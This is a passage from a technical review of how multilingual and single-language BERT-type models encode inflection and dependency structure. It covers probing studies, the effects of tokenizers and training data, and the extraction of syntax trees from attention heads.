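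The exceptions support this reading because grammar predicts them. In Hindi and Urdu, a small word placed after the noun governs its case, and the position after the noun alone received about two thirds of the credit. In Czech, an adjective's gender depends on the noun that usually follows it. In German, the word before a noun, typically the article, was more informative about the noun's case than the noun itself. It is unclear whether the general rule would hold in a more balanced sample, since most of the 42 languages are European and Slavic languages alone supply almost a third of the tasks.

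Acs and colleagues grouped the tasks by language, by feature and by word class, and measured how far each task's credit pattern differed from its group's average. The patterns varied most within languages (an average distance of 0.37, against 0.25 for features and 0.26 for word classes). Knowing that a task concerns case is therefore a better guide to how the models solve it than knowing that it concerns Polish, and an average score for "French" or "German" may hide the more important differences.

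### Inflection and word identity in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) repeated this kind of probing on 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the original BERT to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. It used UD treebanks in six languages, including French and German, and added the control tasks that the earlier layer studies had lacked. Linear probes predicted inflection with accuracy above 0.9 at most depths in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was between 0.8 and 0.9. Selectivity, the margin over accuracy on random labels for the same words, was 0.4 to 0.6. Edmiston's main result seems to hold for much larger models with different training tasks, and memorisation cannot fully explain it.

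Li and Subramani also trained probes to name a word's base form, such as *walk* for *walked*. These probes worked well near the input but, unlike those for inflection, less well with depth. Among the English models, the decline was steepest in the BERT-type ones, and among the six languages it was steepest in Turkish. This pattern is somewhat at odds with the idea that the upper layers turn generalisations back into tokens, which might make the word easier to read again near the top. The test is not decisive, since it used neither Dutch nor mBERT, and a base form is not the same as a token. Still, it gives some support to the suspicion that part of the fading in the Dutch study was a loss of word identity. Li and Subramani point out that choosing among thousands of base forms is harder than choosing among a few inflections, which could explain some of the gap between the two results.

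They also altered inflection by adding the average difference between *-ing* forms and past forms to the vector of *jumped*, which made the probe label it as an *-ing* form. But they measured the effect only on the probe, not on the words the model then predicted, so the experiment shows that the direction is simple but not whether the model relies on it.

### How the vectors of FlauBERT and CamemBERT converge

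None of these probes measures the overall arrangement of the vectors. Fosse, Nguyen and colleagues measured it for FlauBERT and CamemBERT in *Une étude statistique des plongements dans les modèles transformers pour le français*, a 2022 paper at the French TALN conference. They tested whether the vectors of the words in a sentence become more alike from layer to layer, as earlier work had found for English BERT. Their measures included the variance, which is the spread of the vectors around the sentence's average, and the cosine similarity between pairs of words, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

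CamemBERT and FlauBERT showed nearly opposite patterns. In CamemBERT, the variance rose slowly at first and dropped sharply in the last layer, where the vectors also turned towards a common direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.4. In FlauBERT, the vectors gradually aligned until the second-to-last layer, then became less aligned in the last layer, where the typical cosine was about 0.25. Variance rose sharply in that layer, and about ten of the 768 dimensions accounted for the whole increase, regardless of the input sentence. Li and Subramani found a similar effect in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, where a few dimensions with very large values dominate the spread of the vectors. Such dimensions make layers harder to compare, because a layer with larger values contributes more to a weighted mix even when the weights are equal.

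Fosse and colleagues could not explain the contrast between FlauBERT and CamemBERT. FlauBERT's architecture is very close to that of the English BERT, but the English model behaves like CamemBERT. Changing one French model into the other step by step, and retraining it each time, might reveal the cause, but they lacked the computing resources. Two models of the same language can have very differently organised upper layers, even with the same number of layers and the same basic training task. In the Dutch comparison, mBERT's earlier peak therefore need not come from its being multilingual.

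The contrast also affected how well a simple classifier performed. Fosse and colleagues trained one to tell favourable texts from unfavourable ones using the vector of the marker that opens each text. Accuracy rose from 69.8% at layer 5 to 73.0% at layer 12 with FlauBERT, and from 73.1% to 89.6% with CamemBERT, despite a dip at layer 11. After they fine-tuned both networks on the task, the vectors of both models converged strongly in the upper layers, and accuracy reached 93.1% for FlauBERT and 94.5% for CamemBERT. Fine-tuning removed most of FlauBERT's disadvantage, so its low scores as a frozen model were a poor guide to how well it could learn the task.

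## How much of the difference comes from data and tokenizer

When Martin and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT and mBERT to parse four French treebanks, CamemBERT scored 2 to 3 points higher on each in labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words given both the correct head and the correct relation. In natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, CamemBERT reached 82.5% accuracy and mBERT 76.9%.

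Possible causes of this lead include the number of languages, the amount and kind of French text, the vocabulary and the training recipe. Most experiments that try to separate these causes measure task scores and do not examine the models' vectors.

### How often single-language models beat mBERT

In *What the [MASK]?*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2020) collected 177 published results for 30 single-language models, covering 18 languages and 29 tasks. On average, the single-language models beat mBERT in all the common tasks. The lead was 6.4 points in sentiment analysis, 4.4 in named entity recognition, 1.2 in part-of-speech accuracy and 0.7 in recognising paraphrases. mBERT did better only at distinguishing the senses of French nouns, where the training examples were machine-translated from English.

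These averages probably make the single-language models look better than they are. The models' own developers reported the scores, and Nozza and colleagues had not yet verified them. The largest gains were in languages with little text online, such as Yoruba, and Nozza and colleagues suggest that the developers had found text beyond the Wikipedia articles in mBERT's training data. The Yoruba model and RuBERT, the Russian model in Edmiston's study of inflection, were also not independent of mBERT, because their developers started from mBERT's weights and continued training.

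*The ADAPT Enhanced Dependency Parser at the IWPT 2020 Shared Task* (2020) reports similar results from a comparison within one parsing system. In development runs in ten languages, the more specific model beat mBERT on every treebank except one in Polish. Using the same parser removes one source of variation, but the BERT models still differ from each other.

### French text from different sources

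Martin and colleagues tested the effect of the training text by training further versions of CamemBERT, each for 100,000 steps. To match the size of the French Wikipedia, they took 4GB samples of OSCAR and of CCNet, a web collection filtered to resemble Wikipedia.

| Training text | Tagging | Parsing (LAS) | Parsing, spoken French | Named entities (F1) | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 4GB | 97.5 | 88.8 | 79.6 | 89.9 | 78.3 |
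| CCNet, 4GB | 97.7 | 90.0 | 82.1 | 90.5 | 82.1 |
| OSCAR, 4GB | 97.7 | 89.9 | 82.0 | 90.7 | 81.9 |
| OSCAR, 138GB | 97.8 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 91.6 | 81.6 |

The tagging and parsing columns are averages over the four treebanks, apart from the column for spoken French. Training on web text instead of the same amount of Wikipedia raised parsing scores by more than a point and inference scores by well over three points. Increasing the OSCAR text from 4GB to 138GB made almost no difference except on named entities, perhaps because a larger collection mentions more names. Parsing results followed the same pattern when Martin and colleagues used the vectors as fixed inputs, so the choice of text had already affected the vectors before any fine-tuning. With fixed vectors, the larger collection no longer gave better results on named entities.

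mBERT's French training data came entirely from Wikipedia, so the kind of text could account for part of CamemBERT's lead. It is hard to say how much, because these scores are from validation data and the comparison with mBERT used test data. Each version was also pretrained only once, so small gaps may be due to chance.

The experiment varied the amount of distinct French text, but not how long the model trained on French. In 100,000 steps, the 4GB versions went through their text about 400 times, whereas mBERT's training was divided among 104 languages. mBERT's lower scores could therefore still be due to too little training on French.

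For German models, Chan and colleagues kept the DBMDZ vocabulary and changed the data and the masking separately. More data and whole-word masking each helped. The additional data included OSCAR, which changed the kind of text as well as the amount, so this result does not necessarily contradict the French one.

### How a vocabulary splits words

The Finnish word *taloissamme* means "in our houses". A Finnish vocabulary might contain *taloissa* ("in houses") and *mme* ("our") and split the word into two tokens. mBERT's shared vocabulary might offer only *tal*, *ois*, *sa* and *mme*. Both splits are illustrative, but they show the kind of difference that Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, measured in two ways:

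fertility = number of subword tokens / number of words

share of split words = number of words with two or more tokens / number of words

Suppose the Finnish vocabulary contains the first two words of *Koirat haukkuvat taloissamme* ("The dogs bark in our houses") whole, and the third is split into two pieces. The sentence then has four tokens for three words, so the fertility is 1.33 and the share of split words is 33%. If mBERT splits the three words into two, three and four pieces, its fertility is 3 and its share of split words is 100%.

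The Finnish model would start with one vector for "in houses", while mBERT would start with fragments, some shared with other languages, and would have to combine them in its layers. This could change where a probe finds grammatical information. Any effect is unlikely to be just a shift to later layers, though, since in the Dutch study mBERT's probe weights peaked in lower layers than BERTje's.

### Separating the tokenizer from the data

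Rust and colleagues first compared mBERT with existing single-language models in nine languages. The single-language models were much better at parsing Finnish and Turkish, by 5.7 and 5.8 points of labeled attachment score (LAS). The gaps were mostly small in English, Japanese and Chinese. mBERT beat the Indonesian model on everything but sentiment analysis, possibly because the Indonesian model ignores capitalization.

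Both the data and the vocabulary could explain this pattern. The Turkish model's training text was over 40 times as large as mBERT's Turkish text, while the amounts were similar for English, Japanese and Chinese. mBERT's tokenizer also split Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish words into more pieces than the single-language tokenizers did. Only 5.6% of the Arabic model's vocabulary entries appear in mBERT's vocabulary, compared with 66.4% of the English model's.

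To separate the two causes, Rust and colleagues trained four models for each of five languages, using only that language's Wikipedia. They trained two from scratch, one with the existing single-language tokenizer and one with mBERT's. For the other two, they froze mBERT's layers and retrained only its token vectors, again once with each tokenizer. Retraining the vectors with mBERT's tokenizer shows how much of a gain comes from the additional training alone. The table gives the parsing scores (LAS), where "own" means the single-language tokenizer.

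| Language | Existing single-language model | From scratch, own | From scratch, mBERT's | mBERT layers, own | mBERT layers, mBERT's | Original mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 85.6 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Finnish | 94.4 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| Indonesian | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Korean | 87.2 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| Turkish | 73.2 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 67.4 |

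Models did better with the single-language tokenizer in 38 of 48 comparisons across all tasks, including every comparison in Korean. In question answering, the models trained from scratch with it found the exact answer more often in all five languages, by margins from 0.9 points in Turkish to 6.1 in Indonesian. Results for named entity recognition were mixed, and in part-of-speech tagging the choice of tokenizer changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

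Rust and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters as much as the amount of data. Their results support this for question answering but less so for parsing. With Indonesian excluded, the existing single-language models beat the new ones with the same tokenizer by an average of about 2.3 points in parsing and 2.4 in question answering. These gaps reflect the existing models' larger training sets and any differences in training recipe. Switching from mBERT's tokenizer to the single-language one, while training on the same text, raised scores by about 2.6 points in question answering but only 0.5 in parsing. The tokenizer therefore seems to be the smaller factor for syntax, at least in these four languages.

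High fertility (many tokens per word) may not be harmful in itself. A smaller vocabulary splits more words, but *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) reports average scores between 79.6 and 79.7 for what appear to be single-language encoders with vocabularies of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 entries. How well the pieces fit the language may therefore matter more than how many there are.

### Does the number of languages matter?

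The four new models also allow a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of multilingual training. When both use mBERT's tokenizer, the models trained from scratch and the retrained mBERT models share the same vocabulary and Wikipedia text, but only the retrained models have layers trained on 104 languages. The retrained models did slightly better in parsing in four of the five languages, and better in question answering in all five. Finnish parsing was the exception, with the model trained from scratch ahead by 2.1 points, though it also used whole-word masking.

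This is some evidence that multilinguality does little harm when the text and tokenizer match. The evidence is limited because mBERT's layers had already been trained on far more text, most of it in other languages, and that extra training could hide any harm.

Two other results suggest that covering fewer languages does help. XLM-R scored 80.1% on French inference, but Martin and colleagues note that its developers reached 82.5%, matching CamemBERT, when they reduced the number of languages from 100 to seven. *Enhancing deep neural networks with morphological information* (2020) compares mBERT on parsing with BERT models trained on three or five languages. The models with fewer languages usually scored at least as well, even when the parser using mBERT received additional grammatical information. But models with fewer languages generally have more vocabulary entries and more training for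 each language, so these results do not separate the effect of multilinguality from the effects of the tokenizer and the data either.

### Why task scores do not measure structure

Rust and colleagues' experiment also illustrates why a gap in task scores need not come from the layers. They gave mBERT a Turkish tokenizer and retrained its token vectors, leaving the layers' weights unchanged. After fine-tuning, this version parsed Turkish one point better than the version with mBERT's original tokenizer, so better starting vectors were enough to raise the score.

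Fine-tuning further obscures the original structure. In sentiment analysis, it nearly eliminated the gap between FlauBERT and CamemBERT, even though their vectors were arranged very differently beforehand. A high score can also reflect knowledge of names or topics that has little to do with grammar. So CamemBERT's lead over mBERT is no evidence that it represents French syntax more accurately, and equal scores would not have shown that the two models' representations were the same.

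### Newer encoders

French models released after CamemBERT allow another check on the effect of data. For *CamemBERT 2.0*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2024) trained two models with a new tokenizer on 275 billion tokens of more recent text, compared with 32 billion for the original. One model uses the RoBERTa design and the other uses DeBERTaV3, which handles a word's content and position separately in attention and learns by spotting tokens that another network has replaced.

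Tagging and parsing scores hardly changed. On GSD, the largest treebank, the original CamemBERT scored 94.4 in parsing, and the new models scored 94.2 and 94.4. The named entity recognition score rose from 90.0 to 92.0 with the RoBERTa design and 93.4 with DeBERTaV3. This agrees with the earlier finding that more French text mainly helps with names. But several things changed at once, and Antoun and colleagues suspect the grammatical benchmarks have reached their ceiling, in which case they could no longer show an improvement.

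In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) held the text and tokenizer fixed and added a French version of ModernBERT, a faster redesign of BERT that accepts much longer texts. Accuracy on French natural language inference was 81.8% for RoBERTa, 83.3% for ModernBERT and 84.8% for DeBERTaV3. Changing the architecture and training task together made a difference of up to three points, more than the 2.4 points by which CamemBERT had beaten XLM-R. Training ModernBERT on a larger and more carefully filtered collection slightly raised some scores and slightly lowered others. The comparison did not include a multilingual model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by covering many languages.

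In German, the new encoders are the ModernGBERT models, with 134 million and 1 billion parameters. *TabiBERT* (2025), a paper on a Turkish encoder, reports that the ModernGBERT models beat encoders converted from German text-generating models. The new multilingual encoders differ from mBERT in more ways. EuroBERT (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) covers European and other widely spoken languages and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. mmBERT (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 3 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages, more than 1,700 of which were added only in the final phase. It clearly outperforms the previous generation of encoders in classification and retrieval, but its languages, data and training schedule all changed together.

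A larger comparison used T5, which pairs an encoder with a text generator. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) presents 57 single-language T5 models with one architecture and one source of web text. In the languages tested, they beat the multilingual mT5 of the same size at recognizing named entities. They also beat both that model and the much larger mT5-xxl on MultiBLIMP, a multilingual collection of minimal pairs, which test grammar more directly than most tasks. This suggests that size alone does not remove the disadvantage of multilingual models, although mT5 was trained on a different and older collection of text.

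The label "single-language" is less clear for some recent models. *moBERTo* (2026) describes a Portuguese encoder that started from ModernBERT, an English model, and was trained further on Portuguese, much as RuBERT started from mBERT.

### Inside the newer models

Edmiston's classifiers could identify German case from a model's vectors, but they could not show whether the model uses case as a category when it predicts an article. A model could predict *der* by applying a rule about gender and case, or by associating the word with particular nouns and contexts. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) examined this question in six models, including GBERT, ModernGBERT and the multilingual EuroBERT.

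Drechsel and colleagues masked articles in Wikipedia sentences and computed the gradients for the correct article and for a chosen alternative. A gradient gives the direction to change each weight to make an answer more likely. For each swap, such as *der* to *die* in the nominative, they trained a small network to compress the gradients into a single number between −1 and 1 and expand that number into an update to the model's weights. They also trained it on examples of the other gender–case combinations, for which the correct update was no change.

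The updates nevertheless often changed the article probabilities for other combinations, and different updates affected many of the same weights. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The overlap in weights is weaker evidence than the changes in probability, because a model that applied the rule perfectly would still have to produce *der* for several combinations. The compressed numbers matched the intended swaps most closely in the German encoders, with correlations often above 0.9. EuroBERT differs from these models in size, data and vocabulary, so the study cannot show that any gap between them comes from the number of languages.

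*Double Trouble* (2026) directly tests the effect of the number of languages by comparing English-only models with bilingual models that have the same architecture and training recipe. The eight second languages include French, Dutch and German. In the strictest comparison, both models train on English for 1,500 steps, and the bilingual model trains on its second language for another 1,500. Other runs match the total number of steps or use the same English documents. According to the paper's subtitle, bilingual training "leaves language-conditioned effects in shared-language representations", meaning the second language affects how the model represents English. These models are text generators trained on at most two languages, so the effect could be larger or smaller in an encoder like mBERT.

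## Dependency relations in attention heads

Attention weights allow a more direct test of syntactic structure than the scores of fine-tuned parsers. If one of mBERT's heads links words the way a dependency tree does, a fixed procedure can recover the tree from that head's weights without a trained parser.

### From an attention matrix to a tree

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, applied such a procedure to mBERT in 18 languages. They first merged subword tokens into words by summing incoming weights and averaging outgoing ones, as Clark and colleagues had done. Suppose the tokenizer splits *sleeps* into *sleep* and *s* in the sentence *the dog sleeps*. If the weights from *dog* to the two pieces are 0.4 and 0.2, the weight from *dog* to the whole word is their sum, 0.6. If the weights from the pieces to *dog* are 0.9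 and 0.5, the weight from the whole word to *dog* is their average, 0.7. The merged matrix might look like this, leaving out each word's attention to itself:

| From | To *the* | To *dog* | To *sleeps* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *dog* | 0.3 | – | 0.6 |
| *sleeps* | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |

In some attention heads, a dependent attends to its grammatical head, or parent. In others, the parent attends to the dependent. To get one score for each pair of words, Ravishankar and colleagues multiplied the matrix element by element by its transpose:

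s(i, j) = a(i, j) · a(j, i)

where a(i, j) is the weight that word i puts on word j. The scores are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for *the–dog*, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for *dog–sleeps* and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for *the–sleeps*. The last step finds the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words without forming a loop and has the highest total score. Three words allow three such trees, here with totals of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.30. The winner links *the* to *dog* and *dog* to *sleeps*. This is the correct tree, so the UUAS is 100%. But linking each word to its neighbour would have produced the same tree, so success on a sentence like this is no evidence of syntax.

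The procedure can underrate an attention head. The product is small when attention runs in only one direction, as when an article attends strongly to its noun but the noun attends little to the article. The tree must also include every word, even those for which the head has no useful information. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of English BERT goes to the marker that separates stretches of text. In a head that links objects to their verbs, most words other than nouns attend to this marker. Attention to the marker also has little influence on BERT's predictions, so Clark and colleagues suggest that words attend to it by default when a head's function does not apply. Ravishankar and colleagues removed such markers before building the tree, so the links of these words depend on the small weights that remain.

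*More Room for Language* (2024) reuses the product and the spanning tree to study how retrieval affects language models. The product cannot work for GPT-type models because words in them attend only to earlier words, so one of the two weights is always zero, which makes every product zero. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) instead uses the single weight between each pair of words and picks the best head for each relation.

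### Specialised heads in English BERT

Studies of English had already suggested that no single head contains the whole dependency tree. The best head that Clark and colleagues found in English BERT picked the right parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Some heads did much better on individual relations. One linked determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, and another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8%. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance, such as two words to the left, gave 51.7% and 40.0%. The difference was smaller for subjects (58.5% against 45.5%) and almost disappeared for nouns that modify other nouns, as in *house key* (70.4% against 70.2%).

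Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found a similar pattern in BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 384 heads each. The best heads in an untrained network identified at most about 22% of the links for any relation in the comparison, so chance success among hundreds of heads cannot explain the 86.4% that BERT-large reached on objects. But when they built whole trees, the best heads barely beat a chain in which each word depends on its neighbour, even though they gave the procedure the true root of every sentence.

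The syntactic information therefore seems to be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to combine all 144 and reached 61% UAS from the attention weights alone. The probe reached 77% when it also used word vectors from a separate model to weight the heads differently for different words. A probe using only word vectors and distances between words scored 58%, and the full probe scored 30% on a BERT with untrained layers. Structural probes, which extract trees from BERT's own vectors, score somewhat higher, though on the more lenient undirected measure.

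English has a rigid word order, which makes it hard to separate syntax from position. This problem also affected Edmiston's agreement scores. Languages with different word orders offer a better test.

### One head at a time in 18 languages

Ravishankar and colleagues used the Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD) treebanks, which contain translations of the same 1,000 sentences from news and Wikipedia, so the content is constant across languages. They built a tree from each of mBERT's 144 heads for every sentence, and in all 18 languages the best head beat the neighbour rule. It recovered 53% of the links in Czech, against 40% for the rule, and 47% against 36% in English, but only 41% against 40% in French. They describe no separate set of sentences for choosing the best head, so the one-point lead in French may be due to chance.

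Head 8 of layer 10 gave the best trees in Czech, English, Finnish, German, Polish, Russian and Swedish, beating the neighbour rule by 6 to 13 points. The best head for French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese was head 3 of layer 2, which beat the rule by only one or two points. That head may mostly link neighbours and have come first only because no other head produced good trees in those languages.

For individual relations, the best heads recovered on average 88% of determiner links and 85% of adjective links, but these words are often next to their nouns. The averages were 58% for subjects and 64% for objects. Head 9 in layer 3 identified subjects with some regularity across languages. It recovered 60% of subject links in English and 52% in Hindi, compared with 39% and 10% for the best fixed distances. Hindi puts the verb last, so the object and its modifiers often separate the subject from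 the verb, and a head that followed a fixed distance could not reach 52%.

This is the best evidence in the study that an mBERT head tracks a grammatical relation in more than one language. The head could still be following a simple rule, such as linking verbs to the first noun of the sentence, which might also do well because English and Hindi both tend to put the subject first. Sentences with the object before the subject would distinguish the two explanations. Objects gave weaker evidence of sharing, because the best head for them varied much more from language to language.

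### Training mBERT on trees

mBERT's pretraining never rewarded it for making its attention resemble a tree. To find out whether attention *can* take that form, Ravishankar and colleagues attached a parser to mBERT and trained the two together on all the PUD treebanks. In one run they updated all of mBERT's weights. In the others they updated only one part of the network and froze the rest. The table gives the UUAS of the best head for three languages, along with the average over all 18 languages, calculated from their individual scores.

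| Part of mBERT updated | English | Czech | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 47 | 53 | 41 | 49.4 |
| Everything | 71 | 78 | 45 | 66.3 |
| Keys | 53 | 64 | 41 | 55.4 |
| Queries | 66 | 74 | 42 | 62.7 |
| Keys and queries | 65 | 76 | 43 | 63.2 |
| Values | 64 | 72 | 45 | 63.6 |
| Dense layers | 60 | 71 | 42 | 60.1 |

Training greatly improved the results for most languages, mainly in the upper layers, from layer 7 upwards. Part of the gain could be memorisation, since Ravishankar and colleagues appear to have scored the attention trees on the same PUD sentences they used for training.

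Ravishankar and colleagues found that updating the values worked as well for the best head as updating the queries and keys. This is odd because queries and keys determine the attention weights, so updating them should change the trees most. When they averaged over all the heads in a layer, updating the values worked better, with the largest average improvement in the last few layers. Updating the queries and keys improved a few heads but left the average almost unchanged.

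The order of the layers is a likely explanation. Changing the values in layer 5 cannot affect the attention weights in layer 5, but it changes the vectors that enter layer 6. The frozen query and key matrices in layer 6 then produce different weights, and the changes accumulate through the later layers. This is consistent with the best head being in layer 12 for most languages when only the values were updated. The parser also learned from mBERT's final vectors, so its training did not directly optimize the attention weights. Values determine what information moves between words, so changing them can directly improve those vectors.

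Updating the queries worked better than updating the keys, but this difference is hard to interpret because Ravishankar and colleagues describe keys as representing the tokens that attend and queries as representing the tokens that are attended to, the reverse of the usual definition. The labels in their results presumably follow the standard names of the matrices, but the paper does not confirm this.

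They also tested the parsers on other treebanks. The share of words attached to the correct parent was about the same whichever part of mBERT they had updated, even though the attention trees differed greatly. The accuracy of the relation labels varied. The experiment shows that attention can represent trees, but apparently it does not have to for a parser to work well.

### Several heads for each relation

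Choosing one head for a whole tree wastes whatever the specialised heads have learned. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, combined them. They started from a score called dependency accuracy,

DepAcc(l, d, A) = |{(i, j) ∈ E : j = argmax A[i]}| / |E|

where A is a head's attention matrix, A[i] is its row for word i, and E is the set of correct links with label l in direction d. The direction runs either from dependent to parent or from parent to dependent. If a treebank has 200 subject links and the verb attends most to its subject in 150 of them, the head's accuracy for subjects from parent to dependent is 75%.

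Different heads often covered different cases of the same relation. In English BERT, head 9 of layer 3 found the noun for adjectives up to two positions away, while head 10 of layer 7 found it at longer distances, such as from *stable* to *economy* in *a stable, green economy*. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore averaged up to four heads for each relation and direction, starting with the most accurate head and adding others only if the average improved. Across relations that do not involve whole clauses, these ensembles raised English BERT's accuracy from 67.8% to 74.1%, compared with 52.8% for the best fixed distances. Choosing the heads required annotated sentences, but ten were enough to beat the fixed distances on these relations.

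To build a tree, they combined the two directions of each relation, kept the highest score that any relation gave to a pair of words, and ran the spanning-tree algorithm from the known root. Each link in the tree was labelled with the relation that gave it that score. With one head per relation and direction, the trees for English BERT had 37.4% of parents right, hardly better than the 35.5% for a chain linking neighbouring words. With up to four heads per relation and direction, the trees had 52.0% right.

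With the same method, mBERT scored 51.0% UAS on the English PUD treebank, one point below English BERT. When labels also had to be correct, the scores were practically identical, at 21.8% for mBERT and 21.7% for English BERT. Covering 104 languages evidently had little effect on how much English syntax this method can extract from attention. However, English is the most favourable case for mBERT because it had the largest Wikipedia.

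Limisiewicz and colleagues noticed that attention patterns sometimes differed systematically from UD annotation, so they changed the annotation before measuring dependency accuracy, but not before scoring whole trees. In *the cat is an animal*, UD makes *animal* the root, but they made *is* the root. They counted *there* as a subject in *there is a spoon*. In *apples, oranges and pears*, they linked *pears* to *oranges* instead of *apples*.

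These changes raised the accuracy for English subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%, but the accuracy of the best fixed distance for subjects rose much more, from 24.6% to 45.8%, probably because *cat* stands right next to its new parent, *is*. The better fit with the changed annotation is therefore partly due to adjacency. Accuracy on clausal relations fell slightly, from 41.0% to 38.3%.

The heads also did not correspond neatly to UD relations. In mBERT, the ensembles for adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners shared heads in every language except Japanese. These heads seemed to attend to the main word of any kind of phrase. The heads for subjects, by contrast, rarely served for other relations, and they were similar across languages, again except Japanese. French and German also shared two heads for adjectives, although most French adjectives follow the noun. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out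 that a few very frequent ones, such as *petit* and *grand*, precede it.

### Why some languages score higher

The two mBERT studies share nine languages. In the table, the scores for neighbours and the best single head come from Ravishankar and colleagues, and the scores for chains and ensembles come from Limisiewicz and colleagues. The chain baseline links every word to its neighbour on one side, whichever side works better.

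| Language | Usual order | Neighbours (UUAS) | Best single head (UUAS) | Chain (UAS) | Ensembles (UAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | subject–verb–object | 36 | 47 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| French | subject–verb–object | 40 | 41 | 34.7 | 48.3 |
| Czech | subject–verb–object | 40 | 53 | 34.0 | 40.1 |
| Finnish | subject–verb–object | 42 | 48 | 35.5 | 45.8 |
| Indonesian | subject–verb–object | 47 | 50 | 29.7 | 36.9 |
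| German | no dominant order | 36 | 49 | 32.9 | 45.5 |
| Japanese | subject–object–verb | 43 | 45 | 35.9 | 39.0 |
| Turkish | subject–object–verb | 52 | 55 | 38.8 | 29.3 |
| Korean | subject–object–verb | 55 | 64 | 49.3 | 28.8 |

The ensembles beat the chain in every language with subject–verb–object order. Among the three verb-final languages, they beat it by about three points in Japanese but fell far below it in Turkish and Korean. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that mBERT was trained on too little text in verb-final languages.

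Other results make word order a doubtful explanation. Korean gave the highest single-head score of all 18 languages, nine points above its neighbour rule, and the subject head worked in Hindi, which is verb-final. The treebanks are a more likely cause for Korean. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the Korean heads on the GSD treebank and tested them on PUD. Ravishankar and colleagues left Korean out of their parser test because its treebanks follow different annotation practices, and heads chosen under one set of practices may fail under another. The Turkish heads were also chosen and tested on different treebanks, but the mismatch may be smaller, because the ensembles still beat the fixed distances on individual relations (68.0% against 60.0%).

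Ravishankar and colleagues could not explain why French scored so much lower than Spanish, which reached 50%. But the ensembles found 48.3% of dependency parents in French on a stricter measure, more than in German. The low single-head score for French therefore probably reflects the procedure or data preparation more than any weakness in mBERT's French.

Adjacency accounts for some of the apparent differences between languages. UD links content words directly, and languages with rich word endings, such as Finnish, have fewer function words between them. Ravishankar and colleagues list Arabic and Turkish among the easier languages to decode, but the best head in each beat the neighbour rule by only three points. In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) used a different method, building trees by linking words that strongly predict each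 other according to estimates from several language models. These trees reached a UUAS of at most about 50%, generally no better than linking neighbours.

mBERT splits Chinese text and Japanese kanji into single characters, so a two-character word enters the network as two tokens. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that attention in these languages may mostly combine characters into words, so that merging the characters afterwards would leave little information about syntax. Their scores fit this explanation, but they did not test it by varying the tokenizer. The models that Rust and colleagues trained with two different tokenizers would allow such a test for Korean and Turkish.

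The annotation scheme may also favour some languages over others. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) uses structural probes on models for 13 languages to compare UD with SUD, a version that makes function words such as prepositions the parents. UD fitted better overall, especially in languages with many function words. But SUD tended to fit Basque better, and neither scheme was clearly better for Finnish, Korean or Turkish. The probes tested vectors, so these results may not carry over to attention. Still, a gap in UD scores between languages such as Italian and Turkish could partly reflect how well UD suits the models' representations of each language.

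### Phrase structure and shared heads in XLM-R

A test with another kind of tree avoids some of these problems. A phrase-structure tree groups words into nested phrases, so *near the house* forms a phrase inside *the dogs near the house*. Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, extracted such trees from attention in nine languages. They assumed that words in the same phrase distribute their attention in similar ways. The cost of grouping words i to j is

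cost(i, j) = d(i, j) + minₖ [cost(i, k) + cost(k + 1, j)]

where k is the point at which the phrase splits in two, and a single word costs nothing. In one version of the method, d(i, j) measures how far the words' attention distributions lie, on average, from their common mean. The algorithm picks the tree with the lowest total cost. A head that always attended to the previous word would be no help here, because every pair of neighbours would look equally different.

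Kim and colleagues picked the 20 best heads of XLM-R for each language and averaged the results. They then parsed the other eight languages using only the heads chosen on English. Compared with using heads chosen on each language itself, this changed the F1 score by at most 1.5 points in seven of the eight. The score rose from 45.5 to 46.2 in French and fell from 41.6 to 41.5 in German. In Korean, the exception, it fell from 54.3 to 48.9. For comparison, a tree that always branches to the right scored 26.4 in French and 14.7 in German. Some languages did slightly better with the heads chosen on English, possibly because their own validation sets were too small to identify the best heads reliably.

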